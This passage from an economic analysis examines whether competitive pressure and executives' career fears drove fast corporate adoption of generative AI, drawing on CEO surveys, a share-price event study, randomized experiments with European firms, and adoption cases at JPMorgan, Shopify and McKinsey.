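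The surveys also differ on who makes decisions about AI. In AI Radar, 72% of chief executives called themselves the main decision maker, but in the board survey only 47% said the chief executive makes the company's strategic decisions on AI. The board survey let respondents choose the whole executive team instead, while AI Radar asked them to rate their own involvement, and most people give themselves more credit when asked only about themselves.

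BCG ran the Insomnia Index again between 18 June and 5 July 2026, with 645 chief executives. According to BCG's *How Intense Is CEO Pressure Right Now?*, average job stress fell from 66.7 to 64.2, as did the scores for the main sources of stress. Michelman had warned in May that chief executives would soon have to account for their AI spending. If that had started by the summer, it hadn't made them more stressed overall.

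### Who pays for the surveys and who answers them

Dataiku, IBM and BCG all gain when chief executives worry about AI. Dataiku sells software that helps companies govern AI, and the chief executives it surveyed ranked governance as most important for AI success. IBM sells AI systems and consulting. In the foreword to its 2025 study, vice chairman Gary Cohn described a leader's failure to use AI as a "conscious business decision not to compete". BCG advises companies on AI, and AI Radar ends by telling chief executives to invest at scale.

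BCG also gave chief executives much the same advice after both of its surveys. When half of them said their jobs depended on AI, BCG told them to act decisively. When chief executives in the other survey said AI didn't worry them much, BCG's Michelman said their calm might be a problem and told them to set clear targets before their boards did.

The Conference Board, a business research group that doesn't sell AI, found different worries. According to Georgia CEO's *Survey* (2026), 43% of American chief executives ranked uncertainty among the top economic threats for 2026, against 29% worldwide. Their top priority for AI was measuring its return, which 46% of the Americans and 33% of all respondents chose. They seem to have already spent money on AI and to want to know what they got for it.

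The wording of the questions matters as much as who paid for them. People tend to agree with survey statements, especially when agreeing makes them look serious and up to date. In Dataiku's 2025 survey, 94% of chief executives said an AI agent could give advice on business decisions as good as or better than a human board member's. It is hard to believe that so many of them thought this in early 2025. If they agreed with that statement so easily, the 74% who said their job was at risk probably include many who just went along with the question.

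Dataiku also surveyed 600 chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's technology. In *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026), 74% said their own role would be at risk, close to the 80% of chief executives who said the same. Both groups may really be in danger, but the similar answers from people in such different positions could also come from the way Dataiku asks the question.

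Some figures in Dataiku's release are inconsistent. The figure for what seems to be the same fear is 78% in the title and 80% in the first line, and the worldwide share of chief executives under board pressure is 62% in one place and 67% in another. These differences are too small to change the conclusion, but they suggest that a change of a few points between years is weak evidence of a real shift.

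Another problem is that some respondents may not be chief executives at all. Impostors, whom the four-country survey tried to keep out, distort results most in surveys of rare groups. Suppose an online panel has 200,000 members, of whom 100 run a large company. If one in a thousand of the others claims to be a chief executive to earn the fee, about 200 impostors will join the 100 real ones. If 30% of the real chief executives fear for their jobs and 90% of the impostors agree with whatever they read, the survey will show that 70% of chief executives fear for their jobs.

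Harris Poll ran the Dataiku surveys online. The methods notes from Dataiku, BCG and IBM describe the samples' size, country or revenue, but not how anyone checked who the respondents were. IBM states that its 2026 sample includes "equivalent senior leaders" as well as chief executives. None of this is evidence that the samples contained impostors, but one result in AI Radar looks odd. Even the least engaged group of chief executives reported spending five hours a week learning about AI, while the executives recruited by telephone for the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. BCG counted briefings, discussions and demonstrations as learning, which may explain the difference.

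Chief executives can be wrong about their own companies. In August 2025 Columbia Business School and BCG surveyed 1,399 people about how well their organisation treats employees. Three-quarters of the executive leaders rated their organisation as mature in this respect, against 49% of middle managers and 23% of staff without managerial duties. Chief executives who say their company is moving fast on AI, or that everyone knows how much depends on it, may be making the same mistake.

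### What investors thought was at stake

Researchers can use share prices to test whether the stakes were real without relying on surveys. An event study compares how different companies' share prices move around a piece of news to find out which companies investors expect to gain or lose from it. If investors had thought that generative AI endangered established companies with a lot of office work, those companies' shares should have done worse than others when ChatGPT was released.

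Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, found the opposite. They took 19,265 tasks from a database of 923 American occupations and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could help people do each one more effectively. They combined these judgments into a score for each occupation, then used millions of public profiles of employees to estimate how many people each listed American company had in each occupation. This gave them a score for how exposed each company's workforce was to generative AI.

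The researchers sorted the companies into five groups by this score and tracked their shares from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 14 December. Shares in the most exposed group returned 0.44 percentage points a day more than those in the least exposed group, or almost 5% over 11 trading days. In an earlier version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that the gap had passed 9% by the end of March 2023.

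The result held when the researchers compared companies within the same industry, left out the technology sector and allowed for companies that sell AI products, so technology shares alone don't explain it. The gap didn't exist before ChatGPT's release and didn't close after the two weeks.

Eisfeldt and her colleagues think that investors expected these companies to save on labour. After ChatGPT's release, job adverts fell 8% more, and hourly wages 0.6% more, in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another. Analysts raised their profit forecasts for companies with exposed workforces, and those companies' actual profits rose more too. The share-price effect was larger for companies that owned more data. The researchers give this as one reason investors didn't expect newcomers to compete away all of the gains.

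This study is good evidence against the idea that generative AI threatened most established companies from the start. On average, investors saw the technology as good news for companies with many office workers, and a chief executive who adopted it to save money would have been doing what the market expected. But the study measures only relative gains, and in its first version part of the gap came from losses among the least exposed companies. It also covers only two weeks in December 2022, so it can't show what investors thought after they had seen better models.

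Even a rise in the share price can put pressure on a chief executive, and this pressure comes from the company's own investors rather than from rivals. Once investors have paid more for the shares because they expect savings, the company has to produce those savings or disappoint them.

The 2023 version also found that finance and transport companies lost value overall in the two weeks, although the more exposed finance companies did better than the less exposed ones. In property, the more exposed companies did worse, and the researchers suggest that investors may have expected newcomers to displace them. Banks were among the first large companies to spend heavily on AI, so a loss of value in finance fits the survival explanation. But bank shares also move with interest rates and fears of recession, and the Federal Reserve raised rates on the last day of the two weeks.

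### Companies that a chatbot could replace

For a few companies the danger was obvious and immediate. Chegg, an American company that sells homework help to students, told investors in May 2023 that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. Its shares lost nearly half their value in a day. Students could now get worked answers free, or for less than Chegg charged, and many did. In October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut about 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a fall in visitors from Google.

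Two weeks before its shares collapsed, Chegg had announced a study assistant built with OpenAI's GPT-4 model. It adopted generative AI early, under a real threat, and the adoption didn't save its business. One would expect this pattern from the history of newspapers, although it's hard to see what any version of Chegg could have sold to students who were happy with ChatGPT.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, faced the same problem. A programmer who can ask a chatbot doesn't need to wait for a stranger to reply. The site first responded in December 2022 by banning answers written with ChatGPT because too many were wrong, and in October 2023 it cut 28% of its staff. Stack Overflow belongs to the investment group Prosus and has no share price of its own, so investors' view of the threat is harder to measure.

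In early February 2026, shares in much larger software and data companies, including Thomson Reuters and RELX, fell sharply after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. Investors worried that customers would use AI agents instead of paying for specialised software, or would build their own. The companies hadn't yet lost those customers, but a chief executive whose pay and reputation depend on the share price has a reason to respond before customers leave.

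The timing fits poorly with the claim that a threat to survival caused the fast adoption. This drop in software shares came more than three years after ChatGPT's release, when most of the Fortune 500 already used generative AI somewhere. It could have contributed to the rise in AI use among large American firms between February and October. But coding agents had improved a few weeks before the drop, which both frightened investors and gave companies a better product to buy. Adoption would therefore have risen after February whether the cause was fear or better tools.

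Most large companies aren't in Chegg's position, because a chatbot can't fly passengers, insure a house or make cement. Their leaders may still fear that a rival will use AI to do these things more cheaply, but that danger takes years to affect sales and is much harder to foresee.

### Whether chief executives lost their jobs over AI

In Dataiku's 2025 survey, 70% of chief executives predicted that at least one of their peers would lose the job by the end of that year because of a failed AI strategy or a crisis caused by AI. In 2026, 75% expected a peer to lose the job for the same reasons. Neither press release names a chief executive who had lost the job for either reason.

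Chief executives can also agree with the prediction while facing little risk themselves. If each had a 0.2% chance of losing the job over AI in a year, the chance of at least one such dismissal among 2,000 large companies would still be about 98%.

BCG's Insomnia Index includes a model of why chief executives leave, covering five years of departures at the S&P 1200, a group of large listed companies around the world. A chief executive is 24% more likely to leave when activist shareholders target the company, and 12% more likely when its net hiring rate drops by 10%. BCG also names shareholder returns, bad press and the tone of the company's calls with investors as factors, but not AI.

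That doesn't rule out an effect from AI. A failed AI strategy could reduce shareholder returns or bring in activists, and the model would then count the departure under one of those headings. Much of the five-year period also came before boards had spent enough on AI to be angry about it. But a large wave of dismissals over AI would be surprising given BCG's findings, since chief executives ranked activists, the danger most closely linked to losing the job, below AI and at the bottom of their list.

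Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, handed the job to Nathan Schultz in June 2024 and took it back in October 2025, when the company announced its largest cuts. AI had plainly damaged the business by then, but the damage came from customers adopting AI, which is different from a board dismissing a chief executive for adopting it too slowly.

Habib's link between record turnover among top executives in 2025 and disappointing AI spending is weak for the same reason. Chief executives also leave because of age, takeovers, scandals and poor results, and a company replacing its leader has good reason to present the change as preparation for AI. Counting every announcement that mentions AI would therefore overstate the number of dismissals over AI, though counting only those where the board openly blames AI would probably understate it.

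Fast adoption may also be partly responsible for the career stakes. A chief executive who announces a large AI programme and takes personal charge of it gives the board something new to judge them on. Michelman makes this point about the most enthusiastic adopters, who raise expectations with every announcement. Most of the surveys in which chief executives tie their jobs to AI date from 2025 and 2026, after many of them had made such promises. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of why chief executives started spending on AI, though the fear they record may explain why the spending continues.

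## Experiments that told companies what their competitors were doing

Chief executives who report pressure to adopt AI may misjudge how that pressure affects their companies, even if they are right that it exists. Economists have tested the effect in three experiments that gave randomly chosen firms facts about their competitors. The experiments, all run within large European business surveys, are the best available causal evidence on competitive pressure and AI.

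### Three thousand Italian firms

For *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) added questions to the 2025 round of a company survey that the Bank of Italy has run since 1972. The survey covers non-financial firms with at least 20 employees, and about 3,080 firms answered the added questions between February and May. The average firm was 40 years old and had 96 workers, though more than half had fewer than 50.

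Each firm first reported whether it used predictive AI, generative AI or robots. It then guessed what share of its potential competitors, firms of about the same size in the same sector, used any of these technologies. The researchers gave a random half of the firms the real figure, calculated from the previous year's survey. Every firm then estimated how many of its competitors would use the technologies by 2027 and reported its own plans for that year.

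Among firms that weren't told their competitors' actual adoption rate, 93% underestimated it by at least 2.5 percentage points and 5% overestimated it by at least that much. The average guess was 24.6 points too low.

Part of this gap may come from definitions, because the real figure included firms that were only experimenting or that planned to start by the end of 2024. A manager who took "using" to mean serious use would have guessed lower and been right by that definition. Outdated impressions probably explain a good deal of the gap too. The share of Italian firms using AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, after rising by 9 points in the previous four years, so a manager relying on year-old information would have guessed far too low.

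Firms that received the figure expected 27.4% of their competitors to use AI or robots by 2027, while the other firms expected 19.3%. They were also more likely to plan to use robots themselves (44.3% against 37.6%). Chance alone would produce a 6.7-point difference like this about 3% of the time.

Their AI plans hardly changed. The share planning to use predictive AI was 2.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, and the share planning to use generative AI was 0.2 points lower. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. But the estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI, so the experiment can't rule out an effect on AI plans about as large as the effect on robots.

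The robot result also needs some caution because the researchers tested three technologies, and a strict correction for testing three would raise the 3% to about 9%. *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025) also discloses that they registered the trial only in June 2025, after analysing the first answers. However, the firms whose estimates had probably been furthest off raised their robot plans by 11.2 points, while the rest raised theirs by only 3.4. One would expect this pattern if the news caused the change, although the difference between the two groups could itself be due to chance.

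### From a changed belief to a changed plan

The 6.7 points measure the effect of hearing the figure, not the effect of expecting more competitors to adopt. Some firms paid little attention to the figure. On average, firms gave it a weight of about a quarter and their own guess three quarters. The researchers used a two-stage estimate to allow for this and find out how firms respond to their competitors.

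In the first stage, for each point by which a firm had underestimated its competitors' adoption, learning the truth raised its forecast by 0.339 points. In the second stage, the same news made the firm 0.242 points more likely to plan to use robots. So a firm that had guessed 20 points too low would raise its forecast by about 6.8 points and become about 4.8 points more likely to plan to use robots. Dividing 4.8 by 6.8 gives roughly 0.7, close to the published estimate of 0.704, which is how many points more likely a firm becomes to plan to use robots for each extra point of competitors it expects to adopt them.

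This is credible because the firms that heard the figure were chosen at random, so they did not differ systematically from those that didn't. But the division also assumes that the news changed firms' plans only by changing what they expected of their competitors. If managers also took the news as a sign that robots work well, the 0.704 includes that effect and overstates the response to rivals.

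The same calculation for AI gave 0.020 for predictive and 0.066 for generative AI, both indistinguishable from zero.

### How far a push could spread

A slope of 0.704 would mean that a small push to a few firms could spread widely. Suppose a subsidy leads an extra 1% of firms in an industry to adopt robots. The other firms see this and raise their own adoption by 0.704 points. Firms respond to that increase by raising adoption another 0.704 × 0.704, or about 0.5 points, then 0.35 points, and so on. The total increase is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.704), or about 3.4 points, of which 1 point comes directly from the subsidy and 2.4 from firms responding to one another.

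The 3.4-point total depends on the strong assumptions that every firm responds to every other firm in the group with the same slope, carries out its plans, and notices exactly what the others have done. The last assumption is hard to believe, because the firms' average guess was 24.6 points off. If they noticed only half of each increase, the effective slope would be 0.352 and the total would be about 1.5 points.

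Also, the firms forecast how many competitors would use AI or robots, while the 0.704 describes plans for robots alone. A competitor that already uses AI and then buys robots doesn't raise the forecast share, so the chain would weaken at each step.

The slope is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.201, which gives a 95% range of about 0.31 to 1.10. With a slope of 0.31, the total would be 1.4 points. With a slope of 1 or more, the steps would never shrink, and adoption would spread until no firms were left to adopt. The 3.4 points are best read as an illustration of how strong such spillovers could be.

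### Twelve countries and a question about budgets

Three of the same economists then ran a larger test with colleagues at the European Central Bank (ECB), covering 3,316 firms in twelve euro area countries, from Finland to Greece (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, *Innovation without borders?*). This time the researchers registered the design before the fieldwork, which ran from 19 November to 15 December 2025 (Baumann 2025, *Innovation Across Borders*).

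A senior executive answered for each firm, usually by telephone. The executives guessed what share of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI by June 2025, and then what share had done so in Germany, France and Italy. The interviewer read the real figures to a randomly chosen half of the executives. All the executives then forecast both shares for the next 12 months and said what percentage of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

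These firms had also guessed too low, by 14 points for their own country and 7 for the three large ones. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) gives a larger average gap of about 18 points for domestic competitors, with around 80% of firms guessing too low. Some of the "real" figures were rough, because the researchers took them from an earlier survey divided into 96 groups by country, sector and size. For example, they told Finnish construction firms with 50 or more workers that 75% of their peers had invested in AI, based on eight answers. This weakens the claim that any particular firm had misjudged its rivals, but it matters less for the experiment, which tests how firms respond to the figure they are given.

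Firms that heard the figures planned to put 10.13% of their total investment over the next 12 months into AI, against 8.33% for the others. Chance alone would almost never produce this difference. For a firm planning to invest €1 million, the difference amounts to an extra €18,000 for AI, about a fifth more than it would otherwise have planned.

The two-stage estimate separates the influence of domestic competitors from that of foreign ones. Each percentage-point increase in the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest raised the AI share of its own budget by 0.570 points. The estimate for competitors in Germany, France and Italy was −0.224, indistinguishable from zero. The news raised expectations by 4.3 points for domestic competitors and 3.3 points for foreign ones, so the two estimates together imply a budget increase of about 1.7 points (4.3 × 0.570 − 3.3 × 0.224),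 close to the overall increase of 1.8 points.

The 0.570 can't be used in the spillover calculation, where each round's output becomes the next round's input. The Italian slope roughly allows this, but the 0.570 converts a share of firms into a share of a budget.

### Why AI plans moved in one experiment and not the other

The Italian researchers asked whether a firm would use AI by 2027, while Baumann and colleagues asked how much it would spend. Baumann and colleagues also found no clear effect on whether a firm planned to invest in AI at all, but 78% of firms in the group that received no information already expected to invest something. The extra spending came mostly from firms that already used AI. For each point by which they had underestimated domestic competitors, these firms raised their planned AI share by 0.175 points, compared with 0.022 points among firms that didn't use AI.

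Competitors may therefore affect how much a company spends on AI more than whether it starts using it. This fits the economic models, in which beliefs about rivals matter only when the cost leaves the decision in doubt. A firm can start using a chatbot for very little, but installing robots or greatly enlarging an AI budget is a bigger decision. Italian firms that used robots extensively had put a median of 15.5% of their 2024 investment into AI and robots, compared with 4.0% for extensive users of AI. News about competitors affected decisions about both robots and larger AI budgets, but neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

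The two experiments also gave firms different information. The Italian firms heard one figure for AI and robots combined, which a maker of machine parts would probably take to be about robots. The ECB interviewers mentioned only AI, and they called about half a year later, when more firms had moved past experimenting. Cullen and colleagues suggest that managers copied competitors less readily on AI because it was new and most competitors were only trying it out. The later result doesn't contradict this explanation, since competitors' choices may have become more persuasive by the end of 2025.

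It's also possible that the Italian experiment missed an effect on AI. Its estimates don't rule one out, and it excluded firms with fewer than 20 workers, which made up more than half of the twelve-country sample.

### Fear of rivals or learning from them

Firms may have responded to news about their competitors because they feared losing customers or because they thought their rivals knew something they didn't. Only fear fits the claim that pressure drove adoption. To try to separate the two motives, both studies compared firms in different positions. A firm in a market with few sellers can still learn from its rivals but has less reason to fear them, so its response should be weaker if fear is the main motive.

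The table shows the two-stage slopes for different groups of firms. The columns use different units, so the useful comparison is between rows.

| Firms | Italy: robot plans | Twelve countries: AI share of investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In less concentrated markets | 0.567 | 0.803 |
| In more concentrated markets | 0.734 | 0.418 |
| Smaller, by market share (Italy) or sales (twelve countries) | 0.929 | 0.835 |
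| Larger, by the same measures | 0.358 | 0.430 |

The experiments gave different results on market concentration. The Italian result points slightly towards learning and the twelve-country result towards fear. Neither is firm, because the Italian differences could all be due to chance, and the news in the twelve-country experiment moved expectations too weakly in some of the groups for a reliable estimate.

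Firms that saw figures on foreign companies raised their forecasts for German, French and Italian firms but didn't change their own budgets in response. This looks like better evidence of fear, because a Portuguese company can learn from a similar German company that finds AI useful, even though the two may not compete for the same customers. Baumann and colleagues point out that learning could also explain the result. A domestic firm works under the same laws, in the same language and with similar customers, so its choice may be a better guide to whether AI will be profitable.

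The foreign result is also some evidence that executives' answers did not simply drift towards a number they had just heard. An executive told that 55% of competitors had invested in AI might name a higher percentage for the firm's own budget without having changed any plan. But the interviewer read out the foreign figure after the domestic one, so it should have affected answers at least as strongly. It had no detectable effect.

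The German experiment comes closest to testing learning by itself, because it separates good news about the technology from news about rivals. In June 2024, Manuel Menkhoff of the ifo Institute, an economic research organisation in Munich, planned to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups. One group would receive no information, another would read about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and the last would learn how many firms in its industry used AI (Menkhoff 2024, *Firms' AI Adoption*).

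Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, found that the information made firms more optimistic about AI's potential effect on productivity, but no more certain. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. This supports the idea that senior decision-makers' beliefs matter, but the belief that changed was about AI's benefits.

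Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how widespread it was in their industry, which looks like a response to competition. Firms that hadn't yet adopted it became more optimistic about their business after the same news, whereas fear would have made them more pessimistic. Perhaps they took their competitors' adoption as a sign that they could gain from AI later too.

### Most firms thought their rivals were further behind

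Most companies underestimated how many of their competitors used AI, often by a wide margin. This doesn't fit well with the view that pressure explains fast adoption. If companies had hurried because they thought everyone else was hurrying, they should have known or overestimated how many competitors used AI.

The Italian firms that were given no figure for their competitors' adoption expected, on average, 19.3% of their competitors to use AI or robots by 2027. Yet 52% of these firms planned to be using generative AI themselves by then. Many must have planned to adopt a technology that they expected most of their competitors not to be using, so the belief that competitors were far ahead can't have been their main reason.

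Firms in all twelve countries also believed that AI investment was more common in Germany, France and Italy than at home, although six of the countries were actually ahead of the average for those three. Their guesses about domestic competitors varied much less between countries than real investment did, so firms underestimated their competitors' investment most in the countries where AI was most widespread.

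The pressure explanation could still be right, because one dangerous competitor is enough to frighten executives, whatever the average firm is doing. The surveys asked about firms of similar size in the same sector, so they would miss a bank's fear of a start-up or a retailer's fear of Amazon. Executives may also fear what rivals will do in five years more than what rivals have already done.

Even so, firms that underestimate their rivals feel less pressure than the facts justify. The twelve-country result implies that companies would have planned to spend more on AI if they had known what their rivals were doing, so ignorance was probably slowing investment in late 2025, at least among firms like those studied. The same ignorance limits herding, because a company can't copy choices it doesn't know about.

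A supplier's rumours about competitors could plausibly work too, since two sentences from an interviewer raised planned AI budgets by about a fifth.

### Plans, purchases and the size of the firms

The Italian and twelve-country experiments measured plans that executives stated minutes after hearing the news. Some of them will have forgotten the figure by the following week, or found that the project cost too much. Stated plans are still somewhat informative, since American businesses' forecasts of their own AI use have been fairly accurate since 2025. But forecasts can be accurate in total even if a few firms that heard such news later lose their extra enthusiasm.

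Only Menkhoff has reported what firms did a year later. Cullen and the rest of the Italian team planned to question the same firms again after about 12 months and to check administrative records such as employment data. Their February 2026 revision still used only the 2025 answers, though they said they might use customs and tax records to see whether informed firms had bought from robot makers. Baumann says only that a follow-up in the twelve countries may be possible.

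Most of the firms were also much smaller than the companies in the usual story about fast adoption. The twelve-country firms had 113 workers on average, but more than half had fewer than 15. Firms above the median size responded about half as strongly to domestic competitors as firms below it (0.385 against 0.748), although the estimate for the smaller firms is unreliable. If this pattern held for much larger firms, news about competitors would matter less to a company with 50,000 employees. It might not hold, because the largest companies answer to stock market investors, who constantly compare them with their rivals.

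None of the experiments measured whether executives feared for their jobs, but the ownership of the firms in the twelve-country study gives a hint. Families or entrepreneurs owned 46% of the firms, and a single person owned another 34%. Many respondents were therefore probably owners, who have no board to fear, or managers working closely with an owner. This group planned to spend more after hearing about its competitors, which suggests that companies can respond to rivals without any threat to the boss's job. Comparing owners' responses with those of hired executives would be a stronger test, but Baumann and colleagues don't report that comparison.

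## Projects ordered from the top and tools built in-house

Most of the firms in those experiments were small, and many of the people who answered probably owned them. At a bank with more than 300,000 staff, the chief executive's beliefs about AI matter only once they lead to an order, a budget or a piece of software. A few very large companies have described how this happened. Their accounts show how a project worked, but they mostly cover successes, so they are a poor guide to how often such projects succeed.

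### How a project gets approved

At most large companies, a department that wants new software has to request it. The IT department checks that it works with existing systems, security staff and lawyers examine the supplier, and the department head pays for it from the department's budget. Any of these people can stop the purchase, and most of them gain little if it goes well.

Generative AI is hard to buy this way because its benefits are small and spread over many people. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan Chase's chief analytics officer, said in American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* that charging per user had held back adoption because business leaders wanted to know the return on each person. If a licence costs $360 a year, the head of a 200-person department has to justify spending $72,000 before she knows who will use it.

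A chief executive or operating committee can remove this obstacle by choosing one tool for everyone and paying for it from a central budget. Department heads then don't have to justify the cost and won't take the blame if the tool disappoints. That matters if managers fear, as some in Seitz's discussion did, that a failed project could ruin their careers. Approval from the top can therefore speed up adoption even when top executives aren't afraid themselves.

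Projects ordered from the top still need review. McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change* describes how the consultancy planned its internal assistant, Lilli, in 2023. Staff first proposed uses in workshops and interviews. The project team then estimated the value of each use and asked technology leaders whether it was feasible, before a final workshop to set the order of work. The team based its development decisions on security, timing, cost, performance and scalability. An IT department would have made similar checks, but McKinsey made them once for the whole firm.

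JPMorgan runs two kinds of project. In McKinsey's *JPMorgan Chase’s Derek Waldron on building an AI-first bank culture*, Waldron explains that the bank concentrates on a few areas where it expects the largest gains, such as credit, fraud and marketing. It estimates each project's financial benefit before starting and tracks the benefit once the project goes live. Other employees use self-service tools to build small things for their own work, and they don't have to make a financial case for these because they cost almost nothing to build. Waldron thinks much of the bank's work would never make it onto a list of priorities.

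Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, wanted small teams with the authority to make decisions, according to his 2026 shareholder letter, quoted in Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase CEO Dimon*. But he wanted those teams to share companywide platforms for data, AI and coding rather than build their own systems. He accepted that the bank might need a consensus before deploying a platform, so choosing one can be slow even with the chief executive's backing.

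Moving decisions upwards also has a drawback. Constellation Research's *CEOs take control of AI projects* (2026) notes that the chief executives in BCG's AI Radar were more convinced about AI than their technology executives were. It warns that a chief executive in charge of AI projects may sideline a technology executive who raises concerns. Constellation gives no example of this, but it could make approval faster and the decisions worse.

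### Ordering people to use AI

Some executives went beyond approving AI tools and ordered staff to use them. The best-known order came from Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops. In late March 2025 he told staff in a memo that "reflexive AI usage" was now a baseline expectation. He published the memo a few days later because, he said, it was already leaking.

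Shopify required all projects to use AI in the prototype stage and employees to share what they learned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO*. Performance reviews would take AI use into account, and the rules also applied to the executive team. Fortune (2025) highlighted a rule that teams wanting more people first had to show why AI couldn't do the work.

Under Shopify's hiring rule, a manager who once had to show only that another engineer would be worth the salary now also has to show that software couldn't do the job, which is hard to prove. Some managers will give up on the hire, and the company will save the salary whether or not anyone uses more AI. A chief executive who felt no threat from AI might want such a rule just to control costs.

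Shopify is a software company, so the memo also fits the explanation that better models drove adoption. Lütke opened it with what AI could do for Shopify's merchants, not with a threat to the company. But he was trying to motivate his staff, so the opening is weak evidence of what he privately feared.

In *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI*, the research firm Forrester praised Lütke for encouraging employees to teach one another, which it considers twice as important as formal training. It disliked the memo's use of the word "reflexive" and advised companies to use AI judiciously instead.

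### From voluntary use to tracking at JPMorgan

JPMorgan began with a voluntary tool and was tracking some employees' use of AI less than two years later. In July 2024 it introduced an internal assistant called LLM Suite to staff in asset and wealth management. In a memo described by Fortune (2024), the bank told them to think of it as a research analyst. ITPro's *JP Morgan rolls out in-house chatbot to boost productivity* reports that the division's head signed the memo with the division's chief information officer and the bank's chief data and analytics officer, so business and technology leaders launched the tool together.

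But they didn't order anyone to use it. Waldron told McKinsey that people could opt in and that the bank admitted them in phases, which created "a little bit of a fear of missing out" among employees still waiting for a tool their colleagues already had. VentureBeat also describes the uptake as voluntary and credits early users who showed others what they had done.

*JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (AI News, March 2026) cites a Business Insider report that the bank was asking its roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists to use AI tools regularly. Managers tracked how often they did, and internal systems labelled some "light users" and others heavy users. The results might influence performance reviews.

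Then in July the bank asked staff to think about the cost. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026) quotes the finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, telling investors that people didn't need the newest, most expensive model to summarise an analyst's report. The bank's spending on tokens had been trivial in the first half of the year, but he expected it to rise meaningfully in the second.

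By JPMorgan's account, there were no orders behind the first wave of use, so orders can't have caused it. The bank began tracking its engineers' use later, a few months after coding agents had started to work well, so better models are a plausible reason for the tracking. Executives' career stakes are also plausible, because the tracking measures how often people use a tool rather than the results. Tracking also gives a "light user" a reason to run up pointless usage, as staff did at the company Levie heard about, though there is no evidence that this happened at JPMorgan.

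### Who decides on AI, according to surveys

These cases come from companies with unusually active leaders. BCG's March 2026 survey of chief executives and board members gives a broader view. In it, 47% of the chief executives and 39% of the board members said that the chief executive makes the company's strategic decisions on AI. When asked who should be accountable for those decisions, respondents most often chose the whole executive team. BCG calls this the majority view, although no more than 41% of either group chose any one answer. Fewer than 10% of each group wanted a dedicated AI leader in charge.

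Chief executives may prefer shared responsibility because AI affects every department. Sharing responsibility would also protect them if the projects failed, since a board is less likely to dismiss one person for a decision the whole team made. The survey can't separate these motives.

In the written comments that BCG published, board members pushed in different directions. One wanted the chief executive to make the organisation look for opportunities more aggressively. Another warned against rash decisions made out of a feeling of falling behind.

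In many companies, it is unclear who makes decisions about AI. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) covers a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, 37% of whom described ownership of AI-related leadership decisions as inconsistent or unclear. Clear ownership was much more common where AI was highly integrated (85%) than where companies were still exploring it (26%). Having someone in charge may speed up adoption, or companies may settle who is in charge only after AI has spread. Only 5% of the leaders thought a traditional leader-centred model suited AI best, and most preferred some form of shared leadership.

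### Whether companies do better when the chief executive leads

Kearney's *Are CEOs Ready to Seize AI's Potential?* (2025) reports that AI projects went better where top leaders stepped back. Kearney, a consultancy, and the research firm Futurum surveyed 213 chief executives, including some regional heads, at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. They also interviewed 20. Among chief executives whose companies had no tangible results from AI, 92% led AI strategy themselves, compared with 59% at companies with measurable success.

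Kearney concludes that the most successful companies have leaders who deliberately step back from hands-on AI strategy. It thinks central control gets in the way of people who know the work, and recommends that specialist teams and middle managers run the projects while the chief executive guides them.

Most of the successful companies (59%) also had a chief executive in charge of AI. The contrast with the unsuccessful companies depends on very few cases. If 60% of the 213 companies succeeded, which is close to the rates Kearney gives for technology and industrial firms, then about 85 failed to get results, and only about seven of those had a chief executive who stepped back. A few more failures among delegated projects would have made the difference much smaller.

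Causation could also run the other way, because a chief executive may take over AI strategy when it is going badly. The chief executives themselves also reported whether their companies had succeeded, and one who has delegated the work may be less aware of its failures.

Kearney also found that companies with little to show for AI were more likely than successful ones to have taken a rushed "catch-up" approach, with hundreds of uses at once (58% against 45%), and much less likely to measure returns rigorously (17% against 48%). Gilbert's study of newspapers suggests that threatened companies would behave this way. But a company that started late would also be trying to catch up and have little to show yet, whether or not its leaders were afraid.

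### Why companies that banned chatbots built their own

In 2023 many companies that now encourage AI stopped their staff from using it. Samsung banned it after employees put confidential source code into ChatGPT. JPMorgan restricted the chatbot that February, as did several other large banks. OpenAI stored what people typed into the public version and could use it to train later models, and the employers had no contract with OpenAI covering their employees' conversations.

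A ban on consumer chatbots prevents leaks only if staff obey it. Kevin Buehler, a senior partner at McKinsey, says in the interview with Waldron that staff without an approved tool are tempted to put information they shouldn't into a consumer chatbot. A company worried about leaks therefore had a good reason to offer its staff an approved tool as useful as ChatGPT.

For most of 2023, companies could buy few ready-made generative AI tools, and OpenAI didn't release its business version of ChatGPT until the end of August. But companies could already use OpenAI's models through its API, and from March 2023 OpenAI didn't train on data sent that way unless the customer agreed. A company could build its own chat interface on the API and get the same model on better data terms than the consumer version of ChatGPT. McKinsey began giving its staff access to Lilli, its in-house tool, in July 2023,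 a month before the business version of ChatGPT went on sale.

Fear of leaks and a gap in the market are enough to explain why companies built these first tools. Waldron said JPMorgan built LLM Suite itself mainly for safety and security, and he said of the launch, "We didn't rush." His team started work in about mid-2023, and the first large group of staff got the tool in July 2024, about 17 months after the bank restricted ChatGPT. A bank that believed its survival was at stake would probably have moved faster.

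### How an internal tool works

Most internal tools do roughly the same things. Suppose a bank's lawyer wants to know whether the bank can cancel a supplier's contract early.

1. She signs in with her ordinary work account, which identifies her and her department.
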